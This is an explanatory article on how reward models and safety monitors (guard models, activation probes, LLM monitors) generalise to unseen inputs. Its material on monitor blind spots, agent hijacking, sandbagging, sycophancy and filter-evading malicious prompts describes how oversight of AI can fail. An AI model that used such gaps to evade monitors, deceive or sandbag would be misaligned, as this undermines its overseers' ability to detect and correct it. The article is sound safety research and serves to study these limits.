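# How reward models and safety monitors generalise to inputs they were never tested on

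## Reward models, monitors and the inputs they judge

Reward models and safety monitors are machine-learning systems that judge what other machine-learning systems do. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reward model scores how good a response is, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose among its outputs. A monitor checks a language model while it is in use and flags inputs, outputs or actions that appear unsafe. An *evaluator* is either a reward model or a monitor, and a *verdict* is its output: a score, a preference between two responses, or a label such as "safe".

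Developers fit an evaluator to a finite set of labelled examples, then apply it to unlabelled inputs, most of which nobody will ever look at. The problem of generalisation is whether its judgements stay correct on those inputs. In 2026, developers rely on such evaluators both in public products and during training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind runs small classifiers of this sort in Gemini, its public language model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that run on every token a model produces in certain training runs and escalate suspicious activity to automated investigators and, in the most serious cases, to staff.

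### Four kinds of evaluator

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, which is higher for better responses. Most are language models in which developers have replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, call these discriminative, to distinguish them from generative reward models, which write a critique and derive the score from it. Developers use both types to pick the best of several candidate responses, to filter training data for a later model, or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If a task has an objective check, such as a unit test for a program, developers can use that instead. Reward models are for tasks without such a check, where it is also hardest to tell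 whether a score is right.

A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task) to label conversations. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical one, built by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. Its input is one long text with a description of the task, a safety policy divided into categories, the conversation, and the format for the answer. It outputs a few words that label the content as safe, controversial or unsafe and give the category of harm. For a response, it also outputs whether the response refused the request. The team used 1.19 million training examples. Some come in pairs that look alike, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the model does not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes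 a newer guard model from the chipmaker NVIDIA that also accepts an image and a custom policy that whoever deploys it can write in their own words.

An activation probe never receives the text at all. For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and the probe takes those as its input. The simplest design multiplies the activation vector $x_j$ at each of the $n$ tokens by a learned weight vector $w$, averages the results, adds a constant $b$ and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

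$$s = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\Big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations that the language model already computes, but it works only for the model whose activations it was fitted to.

A general language model can also act as a monitor with no further training. The developer writes instructions, appends the material to be judged, and takes the model's answer as the verdict. AlignmentCheck, a monitor for agents (language models that act through software tools such as email or a browser), works like this. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, ran it on traces, which are recorded sequences of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. At each step, the monitoring model received the user's request and the agent's actions so far,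 but not the tool results, and had to answer whether the latest action pursued a goal the user had not set. A single yes flagged the whole trace. Such a monitor has no labelled training set of its own, so it is hard to say which inputs are new to it. The closest equivalent is the set of examples its developers used to settle the prompt's wording.

Probes and language-model monitors work well together. Kramár and colleagues relied on a probe when its score was very high or very low and sent only the rest of the cases to a language model. This combination had a lower weighted error than the language model alone and cost about a fiftieth as much.

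### What preference labels leave open

Guard models and probes usually learn from labels on single inputs. Reward models often learn from comparisons: an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn picks into scores, developers use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that the annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

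$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the squashing function from the probe. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the average, over all the pairs, of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

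with $y^+$ the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. A pair in the right order with a gap of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss before averaging. The same pair in the wrong order adds 2.13.

Now add to every score an amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. The gap becomes

$$\big[r(x,y^+) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y^-) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

and so neither the probabilities nor the loss change. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, draws the consequence that the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. Suppose a model scores two answers about tax law at 5 and 3, and two poems at 1 and −1. Another that scores the poems at 101 and 99 fits the comparisons exactly as well.

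The Bradley-Terry loss leaves a reward model's scores free to shift by a different offset for each prompt. This does no harm when the task is to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, but it matters when scores from different prompts are compared, for instance when a developer keeps the top 30% of a large dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested that case on HelpSteer, a collection of responses with human ratings for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They took six reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of some reference responses to the same prompt, which cannot alter any ranking within a prompt. Selecting by these adjusted scores lowered the mean rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and by at least 0.15 for the three that had learned from pairwise preferences. So the offsets carried information about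 quality, presumably from the underlying language model and from features that different prompts share. The scores were useful here for comparisons that the training labels did not determine, but the loss gives no reason to count on that.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small models with an extra term that tied each prompt's average score to its average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the responses selected by the model with this term were rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by an otherwise matched model without it. The model without the term was slightly better at ranking responses within a prompt (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%), so anyone choosing by the usual accuracy test would have picked the worse model for selecting responses.

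Reward modelling also differs from Bradley and Terry's setting because a single network produces every score, including scores for responses that no annotator compared with anything. In a chess league, a statistician estimates a separate strength for each player from that player's games. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the classical theory does not directly apply to reward models because of this difference.

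### Thresholds, and why most alarms can be false

When a monitor produces a score, the developer chooses a threshold, and the monitor flags everything above it. Recall is the share of unsafe inputs that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both, so developers often fix the false positive rate at a level users will tolerate and accept the resulting recall. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for several of Anthropic's classifiers so that they would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Qwen3Guard offers a coarser choice between a strict mode, which treats the label "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe.

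Someone who has to act on the flags will want to know how many of them are right. That share is the precision, and it depends on how common unsafe inputs are. With recall $R$, false positive rate $F$ and a proportion $\pi$ of unsafe inputs,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Take a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and suppose that one input in 100,000 is unsafe. Ten million inputs then divide up like this:

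| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,090 flags are correct, or about 0.9%. The same monitor has a precision of 99.9% on a test set in which half the inputs are unsafe. Perfect recall would hardly help, since it would add only ten correct flags. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million. Overlooking how precision depends on the share of unsafe inputs is called the base-rate fallacy, a term that *PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies to language-model monitors.

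This monitor's flags are still useful. A flagged input is almost 900 times more likely to be unsafe than one picked at random, and ten thousand flagged inputs are few enough for a slower, more careful judge to review. But blocking every flagged input would block 111 harmless inputs for every unsafe one.

Measured precision is also low at far higher rates of attack. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained scored a randomly chosen hijacked session above a randomly chosen harmless one 88% of the time, but with attacks in 2% of sessions its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when only the mix of harmless sessions changed, between routine ones and ones that resemble attacks. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations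 varied that share. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, gives the same warning about balanced test sets and so also reports precision at assumed rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. *PreAct-Bench* assumed that 8% of cases were unethical, and no model it evaluated met both of what it calls lenient limits, which were at least 70% precision and at most 25% of unethical cases missed.

### Inputs that nobody can list

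Each of these rates is an average over a set of inputs, and that set is always tiny compared with the set of possible inputs. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which is roughly the size current models use. There are then $100{,}000^{1000} = 10^{5000}$ possible strings of exactly 1,000 tokens, perhaps a page and a half of English. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still too many to list. If a writer had just two sensible choices at each token, there would be $2^{1000}$ possible texts, or about $10^{301}$, which is far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Qwen3Guard's training set, by comparison, has about $10^{6}$ examples.

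A reward model or monitor can generalise despite the huge number of possible inputs, because many inputs differ only in ways that don't affect the correct verdict, and a rule learned from a few of them can hold for the rest. Problems arise when inputs differ from the examples in ways that do matter. They may be longer, combine familiar features in new ways, or record behaviour that did not exist when the developers collected the data.

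Length is the plainest of these: Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs, trained on short inputs, did badly on long ones.

The number of possible combinations of features grows too fast for any dataset to cover them. Thirty features that can each be present or absent make over a billion combinations, so a training set can contain each feature thousands of times and still miss almost all the combinations. Harm often depends on the combination. "How do I get this open?" is an innocent question beside a photograph of a jam jar, but more suspicious beside a photograph of a neighbour's front door. Singh and colleagues therefore built a guard model that judges text and image jointly.

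New behaviour is the hardest to prepare for, because there may be no examples to collect beforehand. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model.

Evaluators face a similar problem when an agent uses new tools. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors took as part of its input a count of how often the agent called each tool that occurred in the training data. If a session used only new tools, these counts were all zero, whatever the agent had done with the tools. The detector still returned a score, as evaluators do unless their designers give them a way to abstain. When fewer than about half of the tool calls involved familiar tools, the detectors' ranking from best to worst reversed, so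 a test on familiar tools would have led to choosing the wrong detector.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Developers train an evaluator on examples from the training distribution, $P$, and in use it receives inputs from the deployment distribution, $Q$. Distribution shift is any difference between $P$ and $Q$, and an input is out-of-distribution if it is rare or absent under $P$. Zhao sorts shifts by what changes and what stays the same. $X$ denotes the input and $Y$ the correct verdict on it.

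In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, but the distribution of correct verdicts for a given input, $P(Y \mid X)$, does not. Longer conversations and unfamiliar tools are examples, provided the standard of judgement stays the same. Recall and the false positive rate can each rise or fall, because they are now averages over different inputs.

Label shift is a change in the base rate of unsafe inputs, $P(Y)$, while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(X \mid Y)$, stays the same. Recall and the false positive rate therefore don't change, and the precision formula gives the new precision exactly. The worked example relied on this assumption, which rarely holds exactly. The precision of Abbasi and colleagues' detector rose or fell with the mix of harmless sessions, even when the share of attacks stayed the same.

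Concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, which means that the correct verdict on the same text changes. What counts as harmful differs between a children's tutor and a tool for security researchers, and between benchmarks. In strict mode, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 91.4 on the Aegis benchmark and 68.8 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, by F1, a measure out of 100 that combines precision and recall. In loose mode it scored 76.0 and 81.3 respectively. The two sets of labellers probably defined harm differently, in which case no single setting could suit both. More examples labelled under the old rule do not fix this kind of shift. The evaluator has to be given the new rule, for instance as a custom policy, which NVIDIA's guard model accepts.

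Training a language model against an evaluator can also shift the inputs the evaluator judges, because the model's outputs drift towards whatever the evaluator rates highly, including outputs it overrates.

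## What it means for a verdict to be correct on every input

A verdict is correct when it matches the specification, the written or implied rule that determines the right answer for each input. Let $f^*(x)$ be the correct verdict for input $x$, and $f(x)$ the evaluator's verdict. A claim that an evaluator "is correct" can mean at least four things, and developers can establish some of these far more easily than others from a finite set of labelled examples.

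### Four standards

The most common standard is low average error. For a stated distribution of inputs $D$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f(x) \neq f^*(x)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Published accuracy figures are estimates of this kind. A random sample from $D$ with correct labels is enough to support one. If an evaluator makes no mistakes on 3,000 independent draws, its error rate on $D$ is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This result covers only $D$, and applying it to a different deployment distribution requires further assumptions about how the two are related. Even with an error rate of 0.1% on $D$, the errors can all fall on one rare kind of input, and a user who discovers that kind can choose to send only inputs of that kind.

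A much stricter standard is no error on any input. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs,

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}$$

A single mistake refutes the claim that every verdict is correct, but correct verdicts on only some of the inputs can't confirm it unless the developer also knows something about the specification $f^*$. For any untested input, a second specification could reverse the verdict there and agree with $f^*$ everywhere else, and both would fit every label. With two possible verdicts, $N$ possible inputs and $m$ labelled ones, $2^{N-m}$ specifications fit the labels equally well.

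Knowledge about $f^*$ can close that gap with very few labels. Suppose a pharmacy's guard model must flag every request for a dose above some limit, and the limit is a whole number of milligrams from 0 to 1,000. Two labels, "acceptable" at 40 mg and "unsafe" at 41 mg, then settle the right verdict on every dose. But these labels give no evidence that the rule is a simple limit. If the rule also depends on the patient's age, they settle very little.

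An evaluator that may abstain can meet a weaker standard, which is to be correct or abstain. Writing $\bot$ for abstention,

$$f(x) \in \{f^*(x), \bot\} \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}$$

If the two labels had been "acceptable" at 30 mg and "unsafe" at 50 mg, the guard model could judge doses up to 30 mg and doses of 50 mg or more without risk of error, and pass those from 31 to 49 mg to a pharmacist. In general, an evaluator can safely answer when every specification that fits the labels gives the same verdict. Without any restriction on $f^*$, these specifications agree only on the labelled inputs, so the evaluator would have to abstain on everything new. An evaluator that always abstains also meets the standard, so such a guarantee is useful only with a limit on how often the evaluator abstains.

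The last standard applies to an evaluator that goes on learning while in use. Let $x_t$ be the input it judges at step $t$ and $f_t$ the rule it has learned by then. It makes only finitely many mistakes if

$$\#\{t : f_t(x_t) \neq f^*(x_t)\} < \infty$$

In other words, every verdict after some step $t^*$ is correct. Sometimes the number of mistakes is bounded. For example, if the guard model learns the right answer after each verdict, it can follow the majority of those of the 1,001 limits that still fit the answers so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining limits, so the model makes at most nine mistakes. With infinitely many candidate rules, there may be no bound, and then a million correct verdicts in a row do not show that the model has made its last mistake.

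### Two rules that fit the same labels

Most of the $2^{N-m}$ specifications that fit a set of labels are absurd, and no training method would find them. The serious cases are those where two sensible rules both fit the labels. The 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, describes one such case.

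In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, is a network that predicts what the vault's cameras will show after a given series of actions. The developers want to know whether the diamond is still there, so they train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions about the vault. The reporter is in effect a very capable activation probe. Its training labels come from people who watch the video and answer the same questions.

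Training could produce a reporter that finds what the predictor has represented about the diamond and translates it into an answer. Christiano and his co-authors call this the direct translator. Or it could produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Write $h(x)$ for the person's belief and $f^*(x)$ for the truth. On every training example where the person was right,

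$$h(x) = f^*(x)$$

and both reporters match the label. They come apart when a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator that it is safe.

Collecting more examples of the same sort does not help, because an example on which $h$ and $f^*$ agree favours neither reporter. If they disagree because the picture fools the labeller, the label is $h(x)$, and training penalises the direct translator for being right. To tell the reporters apart, the developers need either labels that are more reliable than the labellers' unaided judgement or a reason other than the labels to prefer one reporter. The report considers several such reasons, including a preference for reporters that are simpler or need less computation, and describes circumstances in which each could still favour the human simulator.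 For example, the predictor might represent the world in concepts so unlike human ones that translating them is more complicated than imitating a person.

The same ambiguity arises for reward models whenever annotators judge answers they cannot fully check. The rules "prefer the correct answer" and "prefer the answer that looks correct to an annotator" fit the comparisons equally well except where the answer that looks correct is not the correct one, and those comparisons support the second rule.

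### When the input does not contain the answer

The reporter in the vault might give the correct verdict on every input, because the predictor's activations may record where the diamond is, but a monitor that received only the video could not. Suppose two situations, $w_1$ and $w_2$, produce the same input $x$ but call for different verdicts. The evaluator computes $f(x)$ in both, so it returns the same verdict and is wrong in one. Adding labels or using a larger model does not fix this. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that reads an agent's actions but not the results of its tool calls, has this limitation wherever the right verdict depends on what a tool returned.

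The inputs from acceptable and unacceptable situations usually partly overlap. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xin Xu (2026) applied a classical bound to this case. Xu's main example is a server that handles requests from several customers. A user asks for the delivery address on file and the assistant states one. If the address belongs to another customer, the server has leaked private data, but the transcript may look normal. The violation lies in a difference between two runs, since the answer would have changed if the other customer's data had been different. Xu argues that other behaviours that worry safety researchers have the same structure, including sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

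Let $P_0$ be the distribution of traces from clean runs and $P_1$ the distribution of traces from runs with a leak. A monitor $M$ approves or blocks each trace, and its balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates on the two kinds:

$$\mathrm{BA}(M) = \tfrac12\big[P_0(\text{approve}) + P_1(\text{block})\big]$$

Always approving, always blocking and tossing a coin all score 50%. The bound is

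$$\mathrm{BA}(M) \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest value that $P_0(A) - P_1(A)$ takes over all sets of traces $A$. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

The proof is short. Let $A$ be the set of traces that the monitor approves. Then $P_1(\text{block}) = 1 - P_1(A)$, so

$$\mathrm{BA}(M) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big[P_0(A) - P_1(A)\big]$$

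and the term in brackets is at most TV by definition. A monitor that decides partly at random is a mixture of monitors that do not, so its balanced accuracy is an average of theirs and obeys the same bound. A monitor reaches the bound by approving exactly those traces that are likelier under $P_0$ than under $P_1$. With a TV of 0.4, for example, no monitor that reads one trace can exceed 70%.

Xu then measured how close language models come. Each of 40 personal fields, such as delivery address or blood type, had a pool of four interchangeable values. A program drew two values from the pool and tossed a coin to decide which went to the user and which to another customer. Clean transcripts showed the user's value and leaks showed the other customer's, so both had the same distribution and TV was exactly 0. To raise TV, the program sometimes drew the leaked value from a different field's pool,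 which produced statements like "your delivery address is O+". TV equals the share of leaks that are mismatched in this way.

Nine older models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, judged the transcripts. At a TV of 0, they scored at chance, as they had to. At a TV of 1, the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, while a 20-line program that checks whether the value belongs to the field's pool scores 100%. Several models gave nearly the same verdict whatever the transcript contained.

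Xu then added one sentence to the prompt, asking whether the stated value was of the right kind for the field. For the seven models tested both ways, the average at a TV of 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closes 61% of the distance to a perfect score. At a TV of 0 it went from 50.3% to 49.2%, and any real improvement there would have meant a flaw in the experiment. So these models could recognise a blood type in place of an address but mostly did not treat it as a sign of a leak until the prompt told them what to check. The transcripts were artificial two-line exchanges. Newer models might not need the hint, but they still could not beat 50% where TV is 0.

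Even when an input contains the answer, a monitor must know how to read it. Xu ran a control in which the leaked value was always one particular member of the correct pool. The distributions did not overlap, so TV was again 1, but the models could not tell from general knowledge about addresses which of four plausible ones signalled a leak. They averaged 49.8%. Labelled examples would have shown them which address it was.

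A developer can improve on chance where TV is 0 only by changing the monitor's input. Xu compared three kinds of information, each with and without an explicit rule for comparing values. The table gives average balanced accuracy for all nine models in the first two rows and for six in the last.

| What the monitor received | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
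| Two actual runs of the request, with the other customer's data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the user's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

When the models saw only one run, the comparison rule required them to imagine the second and compare the two. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, less often than a random guess from the pool would, mostly because the models repeated the value they had already seen. On transcripts where TV was 0, Xu offered the answer "cannot verify", the only one that could not be wrong, but the models chose it just 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean transcripts.

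A second run helps only if the monitor compares the right things. Xu let responses mention a second personal detail in passing, which could also be a leak. Monitors that compared only the requested field caught 99.7% of leaks there but 1.4% of leaks in the passing remark. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in the passing remark. They also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic, because a language model rarely words an answer the same way twice. The method also did not transfer reliably to sycophancy, where two runs and a rule averaged 83.9% but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%.

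Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) outside an experiment, and it is easy to misjudge. In Xu's first version of the test, which was written by hand, two language models certified all 40 fields as impossible to judge from one transcript. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have beaten chance without understanding leaks.

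### Learning from correct examples alone

Even when the input contains the answer, the evaluator has to learn the rule from examples, and the kind of example matters. E. Mark Gold began a mathematical theory of this in 1967 by asking when a learner can work out a language, meaning a set of strings, from strings that belong to it. The learner knows a list of candidate languages $L_1, L_2, \ldots$, and an adversary secretly picks one of them, $K$. The adversary then presents the members of $K$ one at a time, in any order and with repetitions allowed, provided that every member eventually appears. After each example, the learner guesses which language is $K$. The learner identifies $K$ in the limit if, from some step on, it always makes the same correct guess.

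A learner can get stuck on a guess that is too large. If the guessed language lacks some member of $K$, that member eventually appears and contradicts the guess, but no example ever contradicts a language that contains all of $K$ and more. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that a learner can avoid this problem exactly when every candidate $L_i$ has a finite subset $T_i$, called a tell-tale, such that no candidate containing $T_i$ is a proper subset of $L_i$. Once the learner has seen all of $T_i$, it can safely guess $L_i$, because no proper subset of $L_i$ among the candidates also fits the examples.

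Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, carried this over to evaluators. In their model $K$ is the set of true statements and $G$ is the set of statements that a language model can produce. The model hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$. A detector sees the members of $K$ one by one, may ask whether particular statements belong to $G$ or to a candidate language, and gives a verdict at each step. It succeeds if there is a step $t^*$ such that

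$$d_t = \mathbb{1}\{G \subseteq K\} \quad \text{for all } t > t^*$$

where $d_t$ is 1 for "does not hallucinate" and 0 for "hallucinates". This is the standard of finitely many mistakes, applied to one question that the detector answers again and again. The theorem is that a detector exists for a collection of languages if and only if a learner can identify that collection in the limit.

A detector that can identify $K$ can also detect hallucinations. It tests its current guess against a growing list of statements and reports a hallucination if it finds a statement that is in $G$ but not in the guess. Once the guess is right, the detector finds any false statement after finitely many checks. Conversely, Karbasi and colleagues build a learner out of a detector. The learner discards every candidate that lacks an example it has seen. It then runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if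 it were a language model's output, and the detector eventually flags those that are strictly larger than $K$. The first candidate on the list that passes both tests is eventually $K$.

Karbasi and colleagues give an example that uses numbers in place of statements. The language $L_i$ consists of the multiples of $i$, and $K$ is $L_2$, the even numbers. A model that produces the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, because they are all even. A model that produces the multiples of 3 does hallucinate, because some of them are odd. Angluin's condition holds for this collection, so a detector exists, and the paper's statement that none does is a slip. The single number $i$ is a tell-tale for $L_i$, because if a language $L_j$ contains $i$, then $j$ divides $i$, so $L_j$ contains every multiple of $i$ and cannot be a proper subset of $L_i$. The learner only has to guess that $i$ is the smallest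 number it has seen.

Here is the resulting detector at work on five examples. At step $t$ it checks the numbers from 1 to $t$.

| Step | Example | Guess for $K$ | Verdict on the multiples of 4 | Verdict on the multiples of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | multiples of 12 | no hallucination | no hallucination (wrong) |
| 2 | 6 | multiples of 6 | no hallucination | no hallucination (wrong) |
| 3 | 10 | multiples of 6 | no hallucination | hallucinates |
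| 4 | 18 | multiples of 6 | hallucinates (wrong) | hallucinates |
| 5 | 2 | multiples of 2 | no hallucination | hallucinates |

From step 5 on, the detector is always right, but the examples it has received don't prove that it is. If the next example were 1, $K$ would have to be the set of all whole numbers, and the multiples of 3 would have been acceptable from the start.

Detection is impossible for a collection that is only slightly more complicated. It contains the set of all positive whole numbers, $\mathbb{N}$, and every set that leaves out exactly one of them, $\mathbb{N} \setminus \{n\}$. The language model can produce any positive whole number, so it hallucinates unless $K$ is $\mathbb{N}$. The adversary chooses a number to hold back and lists the others in order. If this went on forever, $K$ would be the set without that number, so the detector has to announce a hallucination at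 some point. The adversary then shows the missing number and holds back another that has not yet appeared, which forces another announcement, and repeats this forever. Every number eventually appears, so $K$ is $\mathbb{N}$, the model never hallucinated, and the detector was wrong infinitely often.

If a monitor has learned only from records of acceptable behaviour and an agent does something new, the records alone don't determine whether that behaviour is forbidden or is acceptable but not yet recorded.

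Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every countable collection of languages when the detector is given labelled errors. In their proof, the adversary must go through every possible statement and correctly label each one true or false. The detector reports no hallucination until it reaches a statement that is labelled "false" and belongs to $G$, the set of statements the model can produce. It reports a hallucination from then on. If the model can produce a false statement, that statement appears somewhere in the sequence, and the detector is right from that point on. If the model cannot, the detector is never wrong. Karbasi and colleagues take the result as theoretical support for training on human feedback.

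That support is limited because the detector succeeds once the relevant statement arrives with its label, so it need not generalise. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels this takes and how wrong labels would affect the result. Correct labels on every input would also separate the two reporters in the vault, since one of the labelled cases would be the diamond behind the picture. But Christiano and his co-authors were concerned with situations where nobody can supply that label.

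### Undecidable and intractable verdicts

Even a fully known specification may be impossible to apply correctly to every input. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, considered monitors that have to judge programs by what they do, such as whether code written by a language model is malware. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide such a question correctly for every program. The theorem covers any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, an algorithm that could always tell whether a program will ever print "done" could also solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether an arbitrary calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

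Rice's theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs and memory are bounded, so the theorem does not strictly apply. In principle, a monitor could run a program with bounded memory until the program stops or repeats a state, but a single kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, or about $10^{2466}$. The theorem also allows a monitor that is right about most programs, or one that abstains on the difficult ones. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a provider can restrict a model to inputs or outputs from a list approved in advance, though this makes the model considerably less useful.

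Other verdicts may be possible in principle but require too much computation in practice. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved four theorems about filters, meaning monitors that accept or reject a language model's prompts or answers without access to its internals. Each theorem about prompts assumes a source of innocent prompts too varied for anyone to list in full. The filter must almost always accept these prompts. The theorem then shows that, for some language model, there is a source of malicious prompts that draw harmful outputs from the model but that no filter within the stated limits can tell from the innocent ones. The theorem about answers has a similar form.

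| What the filter judges | Limits on the filter | Cryptographic assumption | Special condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much faster than the language model | Time-lock puzzles exist | None |
| Prompts | Any polynomial running time | One-way functions exist | The model and the malicious user share a secret key |
| Prompts | Any polynomial running time | Public-key encryption exists | The model has a public key, which the filter also knows |
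| Answers | Efficient, but may run longer than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | The filter cannot consult the true measure of harm |

A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Polynomial running time, the usual formal stand-in for "feasible", means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

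These results can apply even when the TV is high, where the innocent and malicious prompts have very different distributions and a filter with unlimited time could separate them. Xu's bound also holds for a restricted class of monitors if $A$ ranges only over the sets that those monitors can compute. For filters within the limits in the table, the largest difference $P_0(A) - P_1(A)$ is close to zero, so their balanced accuracy is close to 50%.

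Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model, but their theorems show only that such filters fail for some possible language models. They concede that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real ones before. In 2016, for example, a thief exploited such a flaw to steal more than $60 million from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a good reason not to assume that a filter will work for every model, but it isn't evidence that filters fail for the models now in use. The theorems also don't rule out filters that use about as much compute as the model itself, or monitors that read its activations, though they don't show that either would work.

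### The cryptographic assumptions after October 2026

All four filtering theorems depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, and in October 2026 a prominent assumption of that type turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for $n$ variables satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, explains the algorithm with which OpenAI refuted it. For a formula of moderate size its running time is roughly

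$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

This eventually falls below $2^{cn}$ for every $c$, but it is still enormous. If the constant hidden in the $O$ were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would be $n$ at 65,536 variables and would fall to $n/2$ only at about $10^{77}$ variables.

Ball and colleagues do not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its failure does not directly affect their theorems. Showing that one-way functions do not exist would require reversing every candidate in polynomial time, and the new algorithm takes far longer than that. It also works only for 3-SAT and close relatives. Fortnow notes that it brings no improvement for problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A proof that P equals NP would rule out one-way functions, but that question is still open, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy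 Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The hypothesis's failure does remove one argument for one-way functions, because *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* gave conditions under which the hypothesis would imply that they exist.

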